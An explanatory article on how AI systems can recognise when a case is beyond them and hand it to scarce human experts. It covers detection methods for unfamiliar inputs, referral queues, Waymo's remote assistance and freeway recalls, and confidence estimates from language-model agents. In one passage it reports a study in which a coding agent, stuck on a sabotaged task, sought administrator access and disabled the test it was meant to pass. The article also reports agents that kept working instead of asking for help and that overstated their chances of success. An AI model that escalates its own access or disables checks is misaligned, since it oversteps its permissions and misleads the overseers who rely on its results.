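# How AI systems can recognise the limits of their competence and hand over to scarce human experts

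## What it means for an AI system to fall back on a human expert

An AI system falls back on a human expert when it passes a case it cannot resolve to a person who can. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) describes this practice in customer support, where a chatbot takes every request first and staff receive the ones it fails to resolve. The paper points to the same two-stage pattern in corporate IT helpdesks and fraud screening. Similarly, a driverless taxi that cannot interpret a blocked road can request advice from a person in a distant office while the car continues to do the driving, which the industry calls remote assistance. Sending a case to a human is a referral (papers also say deferral or escalation). The handover includes the referral, the information sent with it and the transfer of responsibility.

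Few people are available to help when an AI system needs a human. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Outsiders cannot tell whether this ratio is generous or tight, because Waymo and six other companies refused to tell a US senator's staff how often their vehicles need help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

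### Why a person is an unusual kind of backup

Switching to a backup when a machine fails is an older idea in computing, where it is called failover. NIST's *failover*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as the capability to switch automatically to a standby system when the active one fails, typically without human intervention or warning. PostgreSQL's *Failover*, a page in the manual of a widely used database program, describes the usual arrangement. A primary server does the work while a standby server stays ready to replace it. A regular signal called a heartbeat passes between the two, and when it stops, the standby takes over. PostgreSQL's developers advise making the two servers as similar as possible. A standby that keeps up with the primary's data typically needs only moments to provide full service.

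A human expert is worth calling because the expert differs from the AI system. An identical backup server protects against a burnt-out power supply, but if the software gets a case wrong, the backup would get it wrong too. The difference between expert and system also causes most of the difficulties of handing over.

Falling back on a human expert differs from switching to a standby server in how the failure shows and how ready the backup is. A dead server stops responding, but an AI system out of its depth can go on producing answers in the usual format and at the usual speed, so there is no interruption to alert anyone. The standby server already holds the primary's data, whereas the specialist who picks up a referral is busy with other work and knows nothing about the case. The specialist may not have handled a similar case for months, even though automation tends to leave people the hardest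 cases, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983. PostgreSQL's developers recommend switching regularly between the two servers, partly to test that the mechanism will work when needed, but a rarely consulted specialist gets no such practice unless someone arranges it.

Failover also has a known hazard. If the old primary restarts after the standby has taken over, both machines may act as the primary, causing confusion and lost data. Similarly, a human and an AI system can both act as though they were in charge, or neither can. Most driverless-vehicle companies address this by leaving the vehicle in charge throughout. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck acts on a remote specialist's suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. This rule is awkward because the system that asked for the advice also vets it.

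### An invented wind farm, and some terms

Suppose an AI system diagnoses alarms from wind turbines (the example and its figures are invented). In an eight-hour day, 1,000 alarms arrive. The AI can handle 980 of them, and the other 20 are beyond its competence. Two specialists are on duty, and each can resolve four cases an hour, so together they can resolve 64 a day.

The 20 hard alarms would fill less than a third of that time, but they are not labelled as hard, so the AI has to pick them out. It cannot refer every alarm that looks slightly odd, because there is time for only 64 cases, or 6.4% of the day's alarms.

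Suppose the AI refers 60 alarms. Its coverage, the share of cases it settles without a referral, is then 94%. That is high, but it doesn't show whether the AI referred the right cases. If only 15 of the 60 were hard, the other 45 are false referrals, meaning cases sent to an expert that the AI would have handled correctly. At a quarter of an hour each, they take up more than 11 of the specialists' 16 working hours, while five hard alarms go through with nobody looking at them.

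The obvious way to choose better is to use the system's confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Confidence is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, for example. Suppose the turbine AI gives every alarm 98% confidence, and gets 980 right and 20 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find the 20 errors because it is the same for every alarm. A referral rule also needs scores that differ between the cases the system can handle and those it cannot.

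Calibration can also decay, so a confidence score that developers checked against last year's cases may not be reliable for this year's. This can happen under distribution shift, when the cases a system meets in use drift away from those on which its developers built and tested it, as when the wind farm buys turbines with a new type of gearbox. A single case that differs in kind from the earlier data is called an out-of-distribution case. Waymo's expansion to 15 American cities has caused such a shift, and its cars keep running into situations for which they have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

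### Seven links

To get from a hard alarm to a correct diagnosis, the system has to detect that the case is beyond it, decide to refer it, keep things safe in the meantime, send the case to the right person's queue, and brief that person, who then has to take over. Afterwards, somebody should learn from the result. The handover needs all of the first six steps to work. If each works 19 times in 20, and their failures are independent, all six will work for a little less than three in four hard cases.

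When an AI system fails to detect that a case is beyond its competence, the failure is easy to miss. For example, the new gearbox wears in an unfamiliar way, and its vibration resembles that of a loose sensor. The AI reports a loose sensor with 97% confidence, so nobody consults the two people who could have identified the fault.

However, an AI system with evidence of trouble does not always refer the task to a human. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (AI systems that write and run software on their own) solvable repair tasks, then sabotaged the agents' working environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could restore progress, the agent collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs. In 33.5%, it still kept going until its budget of 80 steps ran out. One agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash,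 had the evidence by its fifth step, but then tried to get administrator access and disabled the test it was supposed to pass. The researchers judged whether the evidence was sufficient by matching the agent's commands and the replies against a written checklist, so the 98.6% figure shows that the information reached the agent, not that the model drew the conclusion.

While a referral is pending, the system needs a safe holding state, a condition it can enter and keep at tolerable risk until a human answers. Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing reply should not affect the safety of the truck, whatever the reason for it. The truck would, for example, pull off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, describes an automated pullover as a way to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Stopping is not always enough, because a stopped vehicle can block traffic while it waits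 for an expert's answer. A large power cut in San Francisco left numerous robotaxis sitting in the middle of busy streets, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

A correct referral can still fail if the queue for the expert is too long. On the wind farm, a hard alarm that joins the queue behind 60 others waits seven and a half hours, nearly the whole working day. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which two coding agents work for one person. One asks which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, the other asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, and both stop to wait for an answer. If the first agent could have found its answer in existing records, its question is delaying one that perhaps only the person can settle. Whether an agent should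 ask therefore depends on what the other agents need as well as on its own uncertainty. Montanari and colleagues reach a related conclusion about staffing. In their model, the chatbot's failures are the arrivals in the human queue, so an organisation should choose its level of automation and its staffing together.

The briefing is the information the expert receives with the case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum it should contain: the original goal word for word, what the system has tried and where things stand, the reason for the referral with its evidence, a saved state from which work can resume, and a suggested next step, marked as a suggestion. When Chen and colleagues had a language model grade the tickets their coding agents filed, nearly all the tickets identified the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress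 and whether it had checked its work. An engineer with such a ticket can quickly restore write access, for example, but then has to work out how much of the repair the agent has finished.

The expert then has to give a correct answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was able to reject bad advice, but this did not prevent the manoeuvre.

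An organisation can neglect learning longer than any other link without noticing. If a specialist identifies the gearbox fault and closes the ticket without telling the people who maintain the AI, the same fault comes back as a new referral the next week, and the queue never gets shorter. The vehicle companies at least collect material they could learn from. In their letters to the senator, Aurora reports recording every remote session and Tesla reports auditing a selection each week. Referral counts are informative too. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for workplaces that people and AI agents share, treats a high rate of abstention as a possible sign of missing tools, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do alone.

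### What the human is there to do

"Taking over" can take a few seconds or a whole afternoon, and the letters to Senator Markey show most of that range. The lightest role is to answer one question. A Waymo assistant supplies a piece of information or suggests a path around an obstacle, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool that takes requests from any car. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a similar role in an office. A customer mentions cancelling an order, but the agent finds two active ones, so it asks a colleague a question with fixed options. If nobody replies within a set time, a default applies.

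Approving a single action is different because the system has already proposed what to do. Staff at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, can approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes and that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. This takes little of the expert's time, possibly too little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn that people who only approve tend to disengage and can end up approving proposals without properly checking them.

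A person may also take over the whole case. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stranded car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to clear a fast lane, though as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. After a collision, Waymo's senior response team takes charge of dealing with the police, the passenger and the tow truck.

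Continuous supervision is a separate arrangement, in which a person watches the work and steps in without being asked. Waymo rejects the comparison of its assistants with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher monitors a flight for the whole journey. Continuous supervision suits a user at a keyboard but not scarce experts. If the two turbine specialists tried to watch all 1,000 alarms, they would have less than a minute for each, but a diagnosis takes 15 minutes. Handing over to scarce experts therefore mostly means that the system consults a specialist only rarely, and the specialist answers a question, approves an action or takes the case.

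Feng and colleagues use a different set of roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their consultant and approver resemble the people who answer and approve here, but all five are roles for a user, the party who asked for the work. The difference between a user and an expert matters when interpreting the evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops of its own accord. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Others were to clarify a vague request (13%), to obtain missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). A user can supply all of these without knowing more about programming than the model does. Claude Code also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reads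 this as a sign of some calibration, but concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The turbine AI, by contrast, has its instructions and permissions but lacks the knowledge to diagnose the fault. Research on clarifying questions is therefore more useful for understanding queues and interruptions than for understanding whether a system can tell that a problem is too hard for it.

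## Detecting inputs unlike anything the system was built for

A system needs some sign of trouble to refer a case, and the signs available depend on why the case is hard. Suppose three difficult alarms reach the wind farm's AI. The first comes from the new type of gearbox, so the case is unfamiliar. The second is familiar but ambiguous, because it shows a vibration that, in past records, came from worn bearings as often as from loose bolts. The third is caused by a cracked mounting but looks exactly like hundreds of earlier sensor faults, so nothing seems unusual and the AI wrongly diagnoses another sensor fault.

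Another measurement may resolve the ambiguous alarm, and a specialist looking at the same vibration data may do no better than the AI. The new gearbox needs someone who understands gearboxes, because the AI's list of possible answers may not include the right one. The cracked mounting looks the same as a sensor fault in the data, so no detector using that data can distinguish them. Only an outside check, such as a technician inspecting a random sample of closed cases, will find it.

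Developers often rely on the model's confidence to reveal all of these. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses uncertainty about which known answer is right with uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data at all. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. It may also be unsure about a badly lit photograph of an ordinary dog.

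### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors attach to a neural network that already does the main job. The network converts an input into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer converts the features into a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A detector calculates a single number from the features or the logits and compares it with a threshold. The standard methods date from 2016 to 2022, and researchers still measure new ones against them. These standard methods suit systems that choose from a fixed list of answers, but agents built on language models need other signals as well.

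The simplest is maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. Softmax turns the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to one, and the detector takes the largest:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x), where pₖ(x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

A low maximum softmax probability counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. If the turbine AI gives "loose sensor", "worn bearing" and "ice on the blades" logits of 6, 2 and 1, the largest probability is 97.6%. But softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of 1, −3 and −4 also give 97.6%, even though every diagnosis has much weaker support.

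The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the information that softmax throws away:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

The energy is −6.0 for the first set of logits and −1.0 for the second, and higher energy marks an input as less familiar. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce small logits, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure distance between features. In the Mahalanobis method, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, developers calculate the average features μₖ of the training examples for each answer, and a covariance matrix S that records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. For a new input with features z, the score is the squared distance to the nearest average:

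d(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The matrix scales each deviation by how much variation is normal. Ignoring correlations between features, a deviation of 5 units adds 25 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10. The method treats the examples of each answer as a single oval cloud around their average, which may poorly describe, for example, bearing faults on six models of turbine.

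Nearest-neighbour detectors drop that assumption. They store the features of the training examples and measure the distance from the new input to the r-th closest one, zᵣ:

d(x) = ‖z − zᵣ‖

The system can measure how far a new input is from, say, its tenth-closest training example instead of its closest, so that one unusual example doesn't make every input near it look familiar. However, this requires storing and searching a large set of examples.

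Ensembles use disagreement. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested in 2017, and compare their answers. A common measure subtracts the average uncertainty of the M individual networks from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction p̄:

I(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose five networks each assign a probability of 60% to a worn bearing and 40% to a loose bolt. The average is 60/40, and I is zero because all five give the same ambiguous result. If three networks instead assign 100% to a worn bearing and two assign 100% to a loose bolt, the average is still 60/40, but I is 0.97 bits. Maximum softmax probability, applied to the average, is 60% in both cases, so it cannot separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity as an ensemble can. Ensembles fail when the networks share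 a mistake, because there is no disagreement to detect if all five confidently attribute the new gearbox's vibration to a loose sensor.

### Limits written down in advance

Developers can also list the conditions for which they built the system and check them without inferring anything from the network. For example, they can check that every sensor is reporting and its readings are physically possible, that the weather is within the tested range, and that the vehicle is inside the mapped area. On the wind farm, comparing each gearbox's model number with a list of the models the system was built for would immediately flag all alarms from the new type, including those that every learned score would miss.

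Waymo used limits of this kind after its cars had trouble with floods. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that its cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The cars could detect the flooding, at least in part, but their response was too weak. While Waymo developed a full remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. Every affected vehicle had this interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

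A written limit takes the cars off the road on many wet days when they could have driven safely, and it covers only the conditions somebody thought to list. Learned scores are meant to detect other unfamiliar conditions.

### What the benchmark figures mean

To test a detector, researchers treat one collection of images as familiar, mix in images from other collections and see how well the detector separates them. According to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), OpenOOD, a widely used set of such tests, usually divides the unfamiliar collections into "near" and "far". Near collections contain new classes that resemble the known ones, while far collections differ greatly in content or type. For a network trained on photographs of objects, handwritten digits would be far.

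AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of the two main figures used to report results. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, including ones that would send half of all familiar inputs to an expert.

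The other figure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at 95% recall. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector missed. People who run a referral queue could easily misread this, because they would use "recall" for the share of hard cases found and "false positive" for a needless referral. An FPR95 of 61% means the detector flags 5% of ordinary cases and catches 39% of unfamiliar ones.

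That is roughly where a recent method stands on a difficult test. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector that uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. With the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection as the familiar set, the detector had these results:

| Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
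| Textures (surfaces and patterns) | far | 96.7% | 18.2% |

A similar gap appeared on small images. With CIFAR-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) as the familiar set, the detector failed to flag almost none of the handwritten digits but 37.3% of the images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes.

Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are harder to detect because they share most of the features that the network learned, and training did not require it to learn the remaining differences. Organisations also need their experts most for these cases. In an interview for *Ask a Techspert* (Conroy, 2022), the Google engineer Abhijit Guha Roy compared the problem in dermatology to recognising a pick-up truck as new when the training data contained only other trucks, and said the differences between skin conditions are even subtler. Rare conditions may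 not be so rare when counted together.

The labels "near" and "far" reflect how people see the images, and a network may order them differently. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the familiar set. With CLIP and a score based on how well an image matches the name of each class, FPR95 was 10.3% for printed letters, a near set, but 32.4% for textures, a far one. Replacing CLIP with two other image-and-text models raised the figure for letters to 60.8% with one and 80.1% with the other. The model that gave 60.8% did better than CLIP on pictures of clothing, with 37.0% against 41.9%. A published ranking of detectors is therefore a weak guide to which one will work on another system's data.

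Detection is even harder when a system has to find objects in a scene before it can judge them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tested this with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, trained on a collection with 20 kinds of object. Using maximum softmax probability, the system identified 11.0% of the unknown objects in the near set as unknown, and only 5.7% in the far set. It mistook near objects for known ones more often (32.3% against 18.7%), whereas it tended to overlook far objects altogether. GEN, the best of the three scores compared, reached 16.5% and 10.1%. An object that the network never picks out gets no score, so results from single-object photographs are a poor guide to what a car's cameras will miss.

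Many detection methods already exist, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists 22 earlier ones for comparison. Most were developed on everyday photographs, but newer benchmarks use other kinds of images, such as medical ones in OpenMIBOOD and industrial ones in ICONIC-444. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) compared detectors on these benchmarks, retuning their settings for each one, where possible with a validation sample of unfamiliar images. That is fair to the methods, but the wind farm has no such sample of next year's faults. Its engineers could withhold one known gearbox type from the AI, tune on that, and hope that the next new type is similar.

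*Mitigating Simplicity Bias* also includes a test that adds drawings, corrupted photographs and other altered versions of the known classes. The detector should let these through, because the correct answer is still one of the classes the network knows. A similar case for a turbine is a familiar bearing fault recorded on an unusually cold day. The reading looks odd, but the AI may well diagnose it correctly, and referring it to an expert would waste a quarter of an hour.

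### Twenty hard alarms in a thousand

Even a detector that does well by these measures can refer more cases than the experts can handle, because ordinary cases are far more common than hard ones. Of the wind farm's 1,000 daily alarms, 20 are too hard for the AI, and the specialists have time for 64. A detector that catches 90% of the hard alarms and wrongly flags 5% of the others would refer 18 hard alarms (0.90 × 20) and 49 ordinary ones (0.05 × 980). That makes 67 referrals, three more than the specialists have time for, and nearly three in four of them are false.

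Cutting the false-positive rate to 2% while still catching 90% of the hard alarms would reduce false referrals to about 20 and total referrals to about 38, so nearly half of the alarms the specialists see would be hard ones. Catching all 20 hard alarms at a 5% false-positive rate would slightly worsen the overload. The table also has two rows that use the image results for near and far cases. We shouldn't expect turbine data to give the same figures, but these rows show how an FPR95 of 60.9% or 18.2% would affect a queue.

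| Hard alarms caught | Ordinary alarms flagged | True referrals | False referrals | Total | Hard alarms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 67 | 2 |
| 90% | 2% | 18 | 20 | 38 | 2 |
| 39% (as for NINCO) | 5% | 8 | 49 | 57 | 12 |
| 82% (as for Textures) | 5% | 16 | 49 | 65 | 4 |

In the NINCO row, 12 of the 20 hard alarms never reach the specialists, even though the specialists have time for all 57 cases in the queue. Anyone who watches only the length of the queue would miss this.

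If hard alarms become rarer, the number of false referrals hardly changes. With two hard alarms in a thousand instead of 20, the first detector still refers about 50 ordinary ones, and only one referral in 29 is hard. AUROC and FPR95 don't show this because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Anyone choosing a threshold needs to estimate how common they are, and how serious a missed case and a wasted referral would each be.

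The calculation also assumes that the detector has a fair chance of catching every hard alarm. If five of the 20 are like the cracked mounting, with nothing in the data to mark them as hard, a detector that catches 90% of the other 15 finds 13 or 14.

### Can detection work even in principle?

A detector must recognise unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones, and theorists have asked when this is possible. Fang and colleagues began this work in 2022. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and prove that in several settings no algorithm can succeed. They add that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

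When familiar and new faults can produce the same reading, no rule can sort every case correctly. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the problem can remain unsolvable even without such overlap. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the turbine records contain vibrations at 10.0 and 10.2 hertz, we still can't tell from them whether 10.1 hertz is normal or a sign of a new fault.

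Their paper also counters the pessimism by identifying assumptions that make detection possible. The most useful in practice is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every input the familiar source can produce. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts a new input only if no possibility consistent with the examples would make it unfamiliar. Under this assumption, the procedure accepts any input within τ of a training example, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of τ. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its errors on familiar ones shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows. If the familiar inputs also all fit within a region of limited size, the developers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Without that limit the procedure still works, but the number needed may depend on the unknown source of the data.

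The assumption of a gap holds best when unfamiliar inputs are far from familiar ones. As they get closer, the gap τ shrinks, and the detector needs many more examples to cover the same range of inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well partly because real data and the benchmarks have these convenient properties. If so, a good benchmark score gives little assurance to an organisation whose hard cases closely resemble its easy ones.

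Li and colleagues object on more practical grounds that detectors attached to an ordinary classifier measure whether an input's features are unusual or the prediction is uncertain, not whether the input comes from a different source. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis method could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two largely overlapped in its feature space.

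Li and colleagues then estimated the best result that any feature-based method could achieve. For networks trained on ImageNet, they gave a linear classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, which no real detector would have. Even this classifier could not separate the two cleanly on the hardest collections, though the best possible detector may do somewhat better. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one collection made detection worse on others. They also examined ensembles, larger models, more data and training on sample outliers, and argue that none of these removes the mismatch.

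Part of this criticism is weaker when the purpose is a handover. An organisation then needs to know whether the AI is likely to get a case wrong, whether or not the case comes from a new distribution. Uncertainty about an ambiguous but familiar case is a false alarm in Li and colleagues' sense, but it may be an excellent reason to consult someone. Google's experience with Perspective, a tool that scores online comments for toxicity, suggests this. The engineer Ian Kivlichan told Conroy that when the tool flagged the comments it was uncertain about, human moderators could correct more than 80% of the mistakes it might otherwise have made. He did not mention how many comments the moderators had to read, which is just as important when experts are scarce.

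The rest of the criticism still holds. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs are the most dangerous kind, and the hardest to detect with a score from the same classifier. The model-number check on the gearbox works because it uses information the classifier never had.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly went beyond the limits of their competence on American freeways in 2026 and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, gives the fullest official account. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way.

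Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A better detector of unfamiliar scenes might help with the first problem, but it would do little for a car that detects the cones and still drives between them to avoid what it rates as a greater danger.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The company also took steps to identify planned roadworks in advance, and expanded what its remote assistants could do if a car entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

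Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars drove into closed freeway lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that were coned off for construction.

The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The officers were running what Californians call a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep everyone behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police. A system with a sound fallback would do roughly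 the same, because it could treat flashing lights and a swerving police car as a reason for caution without understanding the manoeuvre.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November after finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide. It had offered the service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.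 By the end of the month it had no finished remedy for them beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs the traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed a software update for this on 6 November. An officer directing traffic is not unusual, and the car had evidently interpreted the gestures well enough to follow them. A detector that scores each image for unfamiliarity could easily fail to flag a view in which the officer is hidden. A more direct safeguard would be a rule that the car stops, if it safely can, when it loses sight of whoever is directing it.

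It is unknown whether any of these cars requested help. The July report mentions remote assistance only as part of the remedy and doesn't state whether any car requested it during the 13 entries. Claims Journal's account of the November recalls doesn't mention any requests either. If the cars made no request, either detection failed or the software treated the situation as one it could handle alone. If they did, the fault was a slow or mistaken reply, or a car that kept moving while it waited. Recall reports could settle this by listing when the car requested assistance in each event and what the assistant answered.

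## How language-model agents recognise that they need help

A classifier gives one answer to each input, so a detector needs to judge only that answer. An agent built on a language model may take hundreds of steps on a single task, and it often can't tell from the request that it will need help. Suppose the wind farm asks an agent to find out why a turbine keeps shutting down and to draft the repair order. The agent reads the alarm log, compares vibration records and identifies the part that has probably failed. It discovers only after this work that the order must state whether the turbine is under warranty, and that two documents contradict each other about this.

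If the agent picks one of the two answers and carries on, the guess will look like any other line in the order, and later steps will build on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

The turbine agent lacks information, not expertise. Confidence signals can help with either problem, but the best-known tests of whether agents ask for help cover only missing information.

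### Signals of uncertainty

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) sorts the usual signals into three groups: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. Researchers designed most of these signals for single answers.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. If the probability is spread over many candidates, the model is uncertain how to continue. Measuring this uncertainty takes almost no extra computation, but the measure combines uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, the probability may be split between "worn bearing" and "bearing wear", even though they are the same diagnosis. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated once answers with the same meaning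 are counted as one. This calibration can be lost when a model is trained further to become an assistant or reasons before it answers, and most agents have had that training and reason at length.

Any model can be asked how confident it is, but the answers are often too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged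 61.7%, but it settled about 10%. The gap may be smaller on problems that somebody else picks, because choosing by the model's own estimates favours problems it overrates.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. An organisation that upgrades its model therefore has to check the new model's confidence scores.

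Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by measuring whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The system generates several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If eight of ten answers give the bearing as the cause and two give a bolt, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and if all ten agree it is zero. This takes five to ten generations per query, according to *How Language Models Fail* (2026), although researchers have trained probes that predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). Repeating a long task takes far more computation than repeating one answer, and an agent cannot send a repair order ten times to compare the results. Like an ensemble, this method misses a mistake that every answer shares.

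### Estimating success during the task

An agent needs to estimate whether the whole task will succeed, and it can update this estimate as it works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models on 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The estimates made after the work averaged 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, against a true success rate of 35%, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%.

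Developers can correct estimates that are too high on average, and a standard rescaling almost eliminated GPT's calibration error. But rescaling cannot make the estimates better at separating successes from failures, and they did this poorly. The final estimates had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An organisation that referred tasks whenever confidence dropped would therefore have sent its experts a nearly random selection of tasks.

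Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. For GPT, it lowered all the estimates about equally, which rescaling could have done with less compute. For Claude, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

Estimates tend to improve late in a task. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models as agents that carry out tasks in an environment, predictions became more accurate as the work went on but were generally still too high at the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early uncertainty did not predict failure in long research tasks.

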